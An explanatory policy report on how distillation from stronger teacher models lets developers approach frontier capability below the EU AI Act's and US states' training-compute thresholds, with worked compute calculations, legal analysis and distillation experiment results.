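# Training on stronger models' outputs: how distillation affects counts of who can build and release near-frontier AI

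## What distillation is and what compute-based counts measure

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Developers have long used it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Many now also train on the outputs of other developers' models, which they can buy without getting access to the models themselves. Governments and researchers often want to know how many organisations could build a near-frontier model, meaning one close in capability to the best in existence. A common method is to count those that can afford the computation. This count may miss a firm that needs less computation because its model learns from a teacher.

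DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, illustrates the difficulty. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. For o1, the competing OpenAI model, the essay offers a "speculative guesstimate" of ten times as much. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that was still in the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. R1's estimated total is less than half of that. Yet o1 scored higher on only six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek published both models' scores. Because labs tend to publish scores that flatter them, Epoch AI judges in *What went into training DeepSeek R1* that o1 was probably still slightly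 better overall.

Distillation doesn't account for all of this, because DeepSeek also found real savings elsewhere. V3, the model underneath R1, clearly beat Meta's Llama 3 70B on benchmarks with about half the training compute. Epoch AI attributes the difference to algorithmic progress and perhaps better data. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of copying from its models, and how much R1 owes to any teacher model is disputed. R1 shows only that a developer could get close to the frontier of early 2025 while staying below the European compute threshold.

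### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For large language models there is a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains where the 6 comes from. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines for developers checking whether the Act's threshold applies to them.

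R1 makes a good worked example because DeepSeek published the inputs. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only a small part of the network, in this case 37 billion parameters. Only those active parameters cost anything. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI adds roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the later training that taught the model to reason, which brings the total to about 4 × 10²⁴. The added amount would double if a second round used as much compute as the first. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would give 6 × 10²⁵ and place R1 well above the European threshold.

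Outsiders have much less information about o1 because OpenAI has not published these numbers. The tenfold gap assumes that o1 started from GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, and that the later training took little compute. Epoch AI's database gives an error range of threefold either way for the estimates Epoch is most confident in, and about thirtyfold for those it labels speculative. If the o1 figure is speculative, the true gap could be far larger than tenfold, or there could be no gap.

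### Why regulators count compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. A compute-based count is an estimate of how many models or organisations exceed a given amount. Both use compute as a proxy for capability, which is much harder to measure.

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for doing so in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Compute correlates with performance. As compute rises, a model's error in predicting text falls along fairly regular curves known as scaling laws, and models with lower error tend to do better at practical tasks. A developer also has to choose P and D before a large training run, so it can give regulators a compute estimate before anyone can test the model. Outsiders can check the figure without seeing the model or the data. For example, a cloud company can calculate compute from how many chips a customer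 used, for how long and at what speed.

More compute also costs more money, so a compute threshold can be converted into a count of the organisations that can afford to reach it. At the chip rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a training run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million. Those figures cover only the final run, not staff or failed experiments, so fewer organisations can train a model at 10²⁶ than have $70 million to spend. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that very few companies make the chips, which helps governments to see who has them and to keep them from others.

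Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with prediction error, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, but each of these correlations is loose. They want regulators to use compute thresholds only as a first filter, followed by proper testing of the models it catches. Others are more skeptical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Hooker, who says "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

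Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to evade because, for a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer cannot simply use less compute and keep the same capability. They accept that the same capability takes less compute over the years as algorithms improve, but they regard this as the gradual progress of a whole field rather than evasion. Distillation fits neither description very well. It changes the training data and can leave the architecture and algorithm as they were. A single firm can also choose to do it as soon as it can buy access to a strong enough teacher model.

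The teacher's developer used the compute behind the student's ability, and it counts toward that developer's total. The compute saving factor measures what the student's developer gains. It is the compute needed to reach a given capability without distillation, divided by the compute needed with it. If the factor were ten, a firm limited to 10²⁴ operations could match a model that would otherwise take 10²⁵. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the actual factor for broad capability is several-fold but less than ten.

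### Where the teacher comes in

Developers build a modern language model in stages, and a teacher can help at each of them, though not equally.

The first stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. It accounts for roughly four fifths of R1's compute. It produces a base model, which contains a lot of information but has not been trained specifically to answer questions. Teacher outputs can enter the pre-training data by accident, or because the developer adds them deliberately. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own account of the model, reports that V3's pre-training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denies adding them deliberately. Any developer that crawls the web now faces a similar problem, so it is hard for a recent model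 to meet a condition of "no distillation at all".

The next stage is conventionally supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects example responses and trains the model to reproduce them. A teacher model's outputs mainly enter the student's training at this stage. The student's developer sends the teacher a large set of questions, discards wrong or garbled answers, and trains the student on the rest. The most useful answers include a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. The maths examples in DeepSeek's own SFT data average about 6,100 tokens, although the final answer to a competition maths problem may be a single number.

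Fine-tuning of this kind takes very little compute. DeepSeek used about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all, and went through them twice. The 6PD formula gives about 2 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the compute used for pre-training. DeepSeek drew most of these examples from an earlier version of its own model, so the expensive part was making a model good enough to write them. A firm that could get examples of similar quality from somebody else's model would avoid that expense. Epoch AI notes that modest fine-tuning on reasoning traces can turn a base model into a competent reasoner, and suggests this as a reason for labs such as OpenAI to keep their traces secret.

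In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training adjusts the model according to how those attempts score. For mathematics, the score can simply be whether the final answer is right. DeepSeek applied RL to the V3 base model without fine-tuning it first, and the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is fairly strong evidence that good reasoning does not require a teacher's traces, although the base model's training data already contained a good deal of other models' output.

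A teacher is less help in RL. It can write problems or grade attempts, but the student has to generate the attempts itself. Nathan Lambert makes this point in his newsletter Interconnects (*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*) and adds that generating the attempts takes most of the computing power used in RL. So a firm that wants to match the best models still needs computing power for this stage. It also needs a base model, which it must either pre-train or get by downloading an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available to anyone.

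### From soft targets to generated text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They wanted to compress a large, slow model, or a group of models, into one small enough to serve many users. They noted that a classifier gives some probability to every possible label, and that the probabilities of the wrong labels are informative. A picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far less likely to be mistaken for a carrot. A student trained to match all of the teacher's probabilities therefore learns what BMWs do and don't look like, whereas one that sees only the correct label just learns that the picture shows a BMW.

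The network first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In this formula, zᵢ is the logit for label i, qᵢ is the resulting probability, and T is a "temperature", normally 1. Raising T evens out the probabilities, so the tiny ones become large enough to influence training. The student learns to match the teacher's evened-out probabilities, called "soft targets", while both run at the same high temperature. After training, the student uses a temperature of 1.

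In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the smaller network was first trained without the standard techniques against overfitting that were used on the large one. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Hinton and colleagues removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected one setting that controlled how readily the student predicted "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test, because it had learned about them from the teacher's probabilities for other digits.

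The same method works for language models, with tokens in place of labels. At each position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and logit distillation trains the student to match all of these probabilities. This normally requires access to the teacher's weights. A customer of a paid service gets only text, which contains the chosen token at each position but no probabilities. Training on that text alone is output distillation. In practice, it is the supervised fine-tuning described above, with examples generated by a teacher. This newer use of "distillation" is now established, although Lambert thinks "synthetic data" is a better name and Epoch AI calls the usage an abuse of terminology.

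This difference matters when counting builders because it affects who can distill a model. Logit distillation is mostly limited to firms that own a strong model or are content to use an open-weight teacher, while any paying customer can use output distillation, including customers the teacher's owner would prefer not to serve.

### Why the number of potential releasers matters

A potential releaser is an organisation that can build a near-frontier model and so could publish its weights, whether or not it would. If governments agreed to keep models above some level of danger out of general circulation, a single open-weight release at that level would undo the agreement, because anyone can copy the files, nobody can recall them, and further fine-tuning can compromise a public model's safety protections, as DeepSeek acknowledges. The outcome therefore depends on the least restrained developer,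 and each additional developer makes a release more likely. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing such a model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 23%. With twenty developers, it is 64%. Real developers' decisions are not independent, because they watch each other (Baidu cited DeepSeek's example when it opened its own models), but the number of developers still matters a great deal.

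Several proposals for such agreements rest on compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would use compute thresholds to trigger a worldwide pause in development. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for training thresholds to work: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters of chips, and models that developers can train below the threshold must remain non-dangerous. Distillation makes the second condition harder to meet. Suppose five developers train above the threshold, all five sign, and inspectors confirm that they comply. If fifteen others can reach the same level below the threshold by training on a stronger model's outputs, they haven't signed and no inspector visits them, so the agreement is much less safe than it looks.

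Whose capability, then, does a compute-based count miss, and by how much?

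## How legal compute thresholds treat distilled models

A compute-based count depends on which operations are included in each model's total. For a distilled model, a regulator could include the operations used to train the student, to run the teacher to produce its answers, and to train the teacher. The teacher's training is often by far the largest of the three. The European Union has rules for all three. American legislators have mostly set a compute threshold without mentioning distillation, although the first version of New York's law did cover it.

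### What the European rules count

The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, includes "synthetic data generation" in that total, alongside pre-training and fine-tuning. Synthetic data is model-written training data, so the legislators had something close to distillation in mind. They didn't specify how far back a developer has to count compute. The detailed rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

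The annex's broad principle is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer trains on synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, it must count the forward passes that generated the data, meaning the operations needed to run the generating model without adjusting its parameters. This includes data the developer discards, so a firm that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100.

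Paragraph 122 lists what developers may leave out. They needn't count the compute that generated publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. They also needn't count the compute used to train "parent" models (the Commission's term for teachers) in distillation. The Commission gives no reason for this second exclusion. One good reason would be that a single teacher can have thousands of students. If each student's total included the teacher's training compute, a model small enough to run on a phone could count as one of the most advanced.

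Under paragraph 121, a developer that starts from another model's trained weights must count the compute used to produce them. Suppose two firms use the same open-weight model. The first continues training it, and the second trains a separate model on its answers. Only the first firm adds the open-weight model's original training compute to its total.

In practice, that firm may have no duties. The guidelines have a separate test for companies that modify somebody else's model, described in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. As a rule of thumb, a company becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers usually uses far less.

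Distillation within one company is harder to classify. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and lists distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate. A developer's small version of its own above-threshold model might therefore share the larger model's legal status. But if the student had its own large pre-training run, it would seem to be a new model, and the exclusion for teachers' compute would apply. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, is stricter, saying that distilled versions must count the original model's compute. That is hard to reconcile with paragraph 122, at least when the teacher belongs to another company.

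The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says on its overview page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, that they will guide enforcement, and it has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the Commission's download page still offered the text of 18 July 2025, with no sign of a revision. *EU AI Act News* (July 2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates guidelines on general-purpose models to both 28 April and 18 July 2026. These dates are probably mistakes, since the second is exactly a year after the real one and the contents described in the update match the 2025 text.

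### A worked example

In an invented but realistic example, a mid-sized developer trains a student model with 32 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text. The developer also buys 100 billion tokens of answers from a teacher model with 1 trillion active parameters, which was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third as many as training, because there is no backward step.

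| Item | Calculation | FLOP | Counts toward the EU total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student on ordinary text | 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Generating the teacher's answers | 2 × 10¹² × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10²³ | Yes, unless the answers are publicly accessible |
| Training the student on the answers | 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10²² | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10¹² × (20 × 10¹²) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | No |

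The student's total is about 3.1 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the threshold. Training the teacher took nearly forty times as much compute, none of which counts toward the student's total. That total would be the same if the teacher had taken ten times as much compute to train, provided that it took no more to run.

The European rule counts distillation, but mainly the part that takes little compute. The teacher's answers add only 7% to the student's total, even at 100 billion tokens, which is more than twenty times the size of DeepSeek's supervised fine-tuning dataset. If the developer kept only one answer in ten, it would have to count a trillion generated tokens, and the total would still be only 4.9 × 10²⁴. To reach 10²⁵, it would need to generate and train on about 3.2 trillion tokens from this teacher.

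The second row of the table is hard to calculate in practice because developers of closed models seldom publish the number of active parameters. Without it, a customer can't calculate how much compute was used to generate the answers it bought. For this student, a rough guess would be enough. If the teacher had 5 trillion active parameters, five times the assumed number, the total would rise from 3.1 to 3.9 × 10²⁴. That is a difference of about 26%, within the 30% error the Commission allows in either direction. A wrong guess could matter more for a developer that is close to the threshold or buys far more text.

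The calculation counts only active parameters, like the earlier one for R1. The guidelines' formula uses total parameters, but as an approximation for some "dense" models, in which every parameter is active for every token. A footnote in the earlier consultation draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), specifies the parameters active in each forward pass.

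Some EU rules still apply to the student. The EU treats a model that can generate language as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ operations, and this student is well past that. Its developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. But it doesn't have to notify the Commission, test for dangerous capabilities or report serious incidents, as developers of models with "systemic risk" must. A count of firms that have trained models above 10²³ operations would include this developer, along with many that are far from the frontier.

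### American definitions

American rules have generally used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European one. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of models above that level. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), who looked for gaps in the order while it was in force, concluded in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that it didn't address distillation and left unclear whether even ordinary fine-tuning counted.

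New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, explicitly covered distilled models. It defined a frontier model in two ways, according to *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. A model qualified if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also qualified if its developer produced it by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model, at a compute cost above $5 million.

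The law defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model "or its output" to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The words "or its output" cover training by a customer who sees only the teacher model's text. The definition would not cover a student model as large as its teacher, or one that learned a great deal from its teacher but remained clearly weaker.

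It is unclear whether the $5 million referred to the compute cost of the distilled model, as Hunton describes it, or of the distillation technique, as Skadden does. At the chip rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations, the student in the worked example would cost roughly $2.2 million to train, and the distillation alone would cost about $150,000. Both figures are below $5 million, but Skadden's reading would exempt almost any firm that pre-trained its own model and used a teacher only for fine-tuning.

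The clause had a larger gap because the law's main duties fell on "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A newcomer that distilled a single model for $6 million would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The clause would mostly have applied to smaller models from companies the law already covered, so it would have added few new developers to a count.

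Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the distillation clause and the dollar thresholds for training costs. The new definition of a frontier model follows California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, and keeps the 10²⁶ threshold. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

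In both states, the heaviest duties now fall on frontier developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says closer alignment with California may help large developers comply in several states. But the revenue test rarely matters for a distilled model, because it applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer in the worked example could use thirty times as much compute and still be below that threshold. A firm of any size could sell or give away such a student model without being a frontier developer in either state.

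### Counting the teacher

Pistillo and Villalobos describe two ways to exploit these definitions. A developer can use an existing model as a teacher to train a student that stays below the threshold but would have crossed it if trained from scratch. Or it can train a teacher above the threshold, keep it unreleased, and sell only a distilled student that falls below the threshold. They note that the second method works only if regulators don't look for models kept inside a company.

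These two cases affect a count of potential releasers differently. A company with a secret teacher model has paid for a frontier training run, so it would appear in a count of firms with enough chips or money even if it is missing from a list of released models. A company that buys another firm's outputs may never have been able to afford such a run, so both the list and the count would miss it.

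*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that developers count everything a project uses, including the training of any teacher model. This would bring secret teacher models into the count. The paper's example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported direct cost of less than $6 million left out the training of an R1 model it had learned from. For services bought from outside, developers could estimate compute from public information and market prices. The paper also proposes a separate cost threshold, because a customer may not know how much compute a closed model used but does know what it paid.

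This is a sensible way to count compute, but it wouldn't catch the firm in the worked example. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens from the teacher would cost $1 million. That is a small part of the cost of a frontier model, because the teacher's owner spreads its training costs over all its customers. Casper and colleagues would also exempt models and datasets that a developer gets for free, partly because their origins are often impossible to trace. The developer of a student trained on an open-weight teacher's outputs would then count only its own compute.

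Pistillo and Villalobos propose two changes aimed more directly at students. One would cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, however little compute the student used. The teacher in the worked example was trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so its student would be covered in Europe and under an American threshold of 10²⁶. If regulators published a list of models above the threshold, the customer wouldn't have to know exactly how much compute the teacher used.

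This rule would cover far too much. A university that fine-tuned a tiny model on a few thousand answers from a leading chatbot would have the same duties as the chatbot's developer. Pistillo and Villalobos expected the burden on regulators to be small because, when they wrote, few organisations had trained models above even 10²⁴ operations. But student models can be any size, so the small number of such organisations doesn't limit how many students there could be. The two authors acknowledge in a footnote that cheap techniques could attract many more developers, and mention Orca, which a team of six people trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

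The rule would also need a minimum amount of teaching, since almost any model trained on recent web pages has learned something from an above-threshold teacher. It would also need to cover students that become teachers. Suppose one firm distils a frontier model into a student trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and a second firm trains its own model on that student's outputs. The second firm's immediate teacher is below the threshold, so its model would escape the rule unless legal status passes from each teacher to its student.

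Pistillo and Villalobos also propose lowering the threshold for distilled models by the compute saving factor. They assume savings of up to about tenfold, which would make the threshold 10²⁴ in Europe and 10²⁵ in the United States. This fits the problem better because it leaves out tiny students and doesn't require knowing how large the teacher was. The student in the worked example, at 3.1 × 10²⁴, would be covered in Europe but not in the United States.

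However, the result depends heavily on the factor, and ten is the upper estimate, inferred largely from how much smaller students are than their teachers. If the true saving were 2.5-fold, the equivalent European threshold would be 4 × 10²⁴, and the same student would be below it. A threshold of 10²⁴ would then cover some students no more capable than an ordinary model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the law's existing threshold of 10²⁵. The proposal also applies a single factor to every developer who distils, although the saving should vary with how good the teacher is, how much of its output the student sees and which skills are measured.

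Both proposals depend on honest reporting. A company that broke a supplier's terms to get its training data has a strong reason not to tell a regulator, and without that information the regulator could not apply either rule.

### Which generated data should count

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, asked outside experts how to count cumulative compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Heim, responded in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*. They would include compute by default but count less of the compute used in distillation than the Commission does.

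Under their main test, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on that model's current state. They count distillation with "soft labels", the teacher's probabilities. But they would exclude ordinary synthetic text, because a developer can store it and reuse it to train a different model. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for it.

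In the worked example, the teacher's 2 × 10²³ operations would therefore not count toward the total. If the developer had matched the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, those operations would count in principle, but at 7% of the total they could go without detailed tracking. Erben and colleagues also describe a real case, in which the Allen Institute for AI improved its Tülu 405B model by training it to prefer the better of two answers. Several outside models wrote the answers and another, such as GPT-4o, graded them. Under the study's rules, none of the compute used for writing or grading would count. The operations that do count total about 5 × 10²⁰, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model's training.

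There are practical reasons for excluding synthetic text. A firm that generates its own data and one that buys the same data end up with the same model, so it would be odd to give them different compute totals. Auditors may also be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote a given document. But the line between text and probabilities is less clear than the study suggests. If a frozen teacher computes its probabilities for a fixed set of documents, they don't depend on the student's current state, and another developer with a compatible student could reuse them. Under the study's own questions, they might not count. The probabilities do depend on the student's current state when the teacher scores an answer the student has just written. The study lists the treatment of distillation as an open challenge and acknowledges that leaving out synthetic data is hard to reconcile with recital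 111.

An industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked the Commission to drop the requirement to count this compute. It argues that developers rarely put a whole synthetic dataset into their final training data, and that calculating the compute used to generate the part they keep is technically infeasible. The Commission kept the requirement and included discarded data, which avoids some of the difficulty because a developer can record what it generated for a model without tracing which parts it kept.

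The objection has some force for pre-training, where a company may mix data that different teams made over several years for different models. It is much weaker for a firm that buys a teacher's answers, since the supplier bills by the token and the firm has the invoices. Either way, the disputed compute is small. Removing the teacher's answers from the worked example lowers the total from 3.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Even perfect records wouldn't bring the student much closer to the threshold as long as the teacher's own training isn't counted.

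### Judging the model by what it can do

The remaining option is to test a model's abilities, regardless of how it got them. European law already allows this. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and using more than 10²⁵ operations in training only creates a presumption that they do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Erben and colleagues rely on this power when they recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶. They expect the threshold to cover the largest models and designation to cover smaller ones that turn out to be dangerous.

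A 2024 draft of SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, took a similar approach. It would have covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on benchmarks as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos record that the final version dropped this test, and the governor vetoed the bill. The draft would have covered any distilled model that performed well enough, regardless of which model it learned from. Because the standard was fixed at the 2024 level, the law would have covered more and more models as training became more efficient.

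The European Commission expects the level of "high-impact capabilities" to rise as the best models improve. A distilled model that stays a little behind its teacher might therefore never match the most advanced models, even if it can do things that worried regulators a year earlier. The Commission could still decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, but it would have to justify that decision for the particular model.

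The Commission would also have to find the model. Under the current rules, a developer that trains a model from scratch has to notify the Commission only if the model's training compute crosses the threshold. The developer in the worked example has no such duty, even if its student model matches the teacher. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform much better than their declared compute would predict. They meant this as a way to detect under-reporting, but it could also flag a heavily distilled model. The comparison couldn't show that distillation was the cause, since better algorithms or data would have the same effect, but the cause doesn't matter for a decision about capability.

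Benchmark scores vary with the wording of the questions, a developer can train a model to underperform, and the version regulators test may not be the one customers use. The industry submission nevertheless calls capability evaluations the best measure and proposes them as an optional alternative to compute thresholds. This option would mostly help developers above the threshold who want to show that their models aren't especially capable, since developers below it would have no reason to ask for the test.

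A more basic limitation of capability tests is that they can only be run on models that already exist. They can show which firms have built a near-frontier model, but a count of potential releasers also has to include firms that could build one next. Tests may come too late for open-weight models in particular. When the Commission designates a model because of its capabilities, the extra duties begin once it has informed the developer. If the weights are already public by then, those duties bind the developer but not the people who have downloaded a copy.

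## What students learn from teachers in controlled experiments

The rules on teacher compute matter only if training on a teacher's outputs makes a student more capable. In 2023 the best evidence suggested it mostly didn't. Results since 2025 are much more favourable to distillation, at least for mathematics, science and programming problems whose answers are easy to check. But the gains depend heavily on how good the student already was.

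### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this more carefully in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Their student models were GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two versions of Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion). The team trained them on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers that others had already put online, so it didn't have to buy anything from OpenAI.

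About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which, and rated roughly 70% of the students' answers as equal or better. On benchmarks of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, however, the students did no better than the base models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. Training on more of ChatGPT's text didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

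The students had mostly learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time, and the student with the most training did so 81%. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. A crowd worker without expertise or much time could easily miss the errors in a confident, well-organised answer.

Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual recall. Training on them raised the 13B student's score on that test from 20% to 27%, nearly two thirds of the way to ChatGPT's 31%. Training the student on the broad mix of conversations instead lowered its score from 20% to 15%. So the teacher's text could improve a student on the kind of question it covered, but a dataset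 perhaps a thousandth the size of the pre-training data couldn't cover everything ChatGPT knew.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should work on better base models instead of training on stronger models' outputs. They added that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy the behaviour of another group's model. On this evidence, distillation would hardly change the number of groups that could release near-frontier models, because pre-training a strong base model takes most of the compute.

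The similarity between a student's answers and its teacher's is a poor guide to how much the student has learned. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on answers from larger models in the same families. For Qwen, the similarity in meaning between student and teacher answers rose from 0.79 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. A judge model still picked out the teacher's answers more often than chance, and technical questions were among the easiest to tell apart.

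### What reasoning traces changed

ChatGPT's answers in 2023 contained little of the work behind them. From late 2024, some developers let users see their models' reasoning traces. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) say this made it possible to train small reasoning models by distillation. A trace often shows the model trying an approach, finding a mistake and starting again. A student model learns facts more or less one at a time, but it can use a habit like checking a result on problems it has never seen. Learning such habits from traces probably explains much of the difference from 2023, though base models had also improved and developers were using far more teacher text.

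In the best-known experiment, DeepSeek fine-tuned several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the roughly 800,000 examples it had collected for R1. Those examples contained nearly thirty times as much text as the largest dataset in the 2023 study. DeepSeek did not apply RL to the students after fine-tuning. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly in a single attempt, as reported in *DeepSeek-R1*.

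| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o (no distillation from R1) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

AIME is a competition for strong American high-school students, with 30 problems a year. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, most of them easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which people with doctorates in the relevant subject score about 70%.

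The 32B student came within about seven points of R1 on AIME and nine on GPQA. The gap grows as the student shrinks, slowly at first and then quickly. Scores fall by three points on both tests from 32B to 14B, but by 27 points on AIME and 15 on GPQA from 7B to 1.5B. The 1.5B student's GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. MATH-500 shows little of this decline because even the 7B student answers nearly every question correctly.

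A student's performance depends on more than its size. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into Meta's Llama models, and the 70B version scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly below a Qwen student less than half its size, though it scored three points higher on GPQA. The two families had different pre-training, and Qwen may have learned more mathematics.

A second DeepSeek experiment better isolates the teacher's contribution. The company trained the 32B Qwen2.5 base model with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science problems, without using R1's examples. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, 55.0% on GPQA and 40.2% on code problems, while the distilled version scored 72.6%, 62.1% and 57.2%. The RL also used far more computing power than the fine-tuning on R1's examples. A better RL recipe might narrow the gap, but in early 2025 a firm with a 32B model and a modest budget would clearly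 have done better to train on R1's outputs than to repeat DeepSeek's RL at a smaller scale.

### How much teaching a student needs

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 32B chat version of Qwen2.5 on only 1,000 examples, using traces from a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The examples totaled 4.7 million tokens, about a thousandth of DeepSeek's dataset, and training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The student's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024, where the teacher scored 60.0%, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA.

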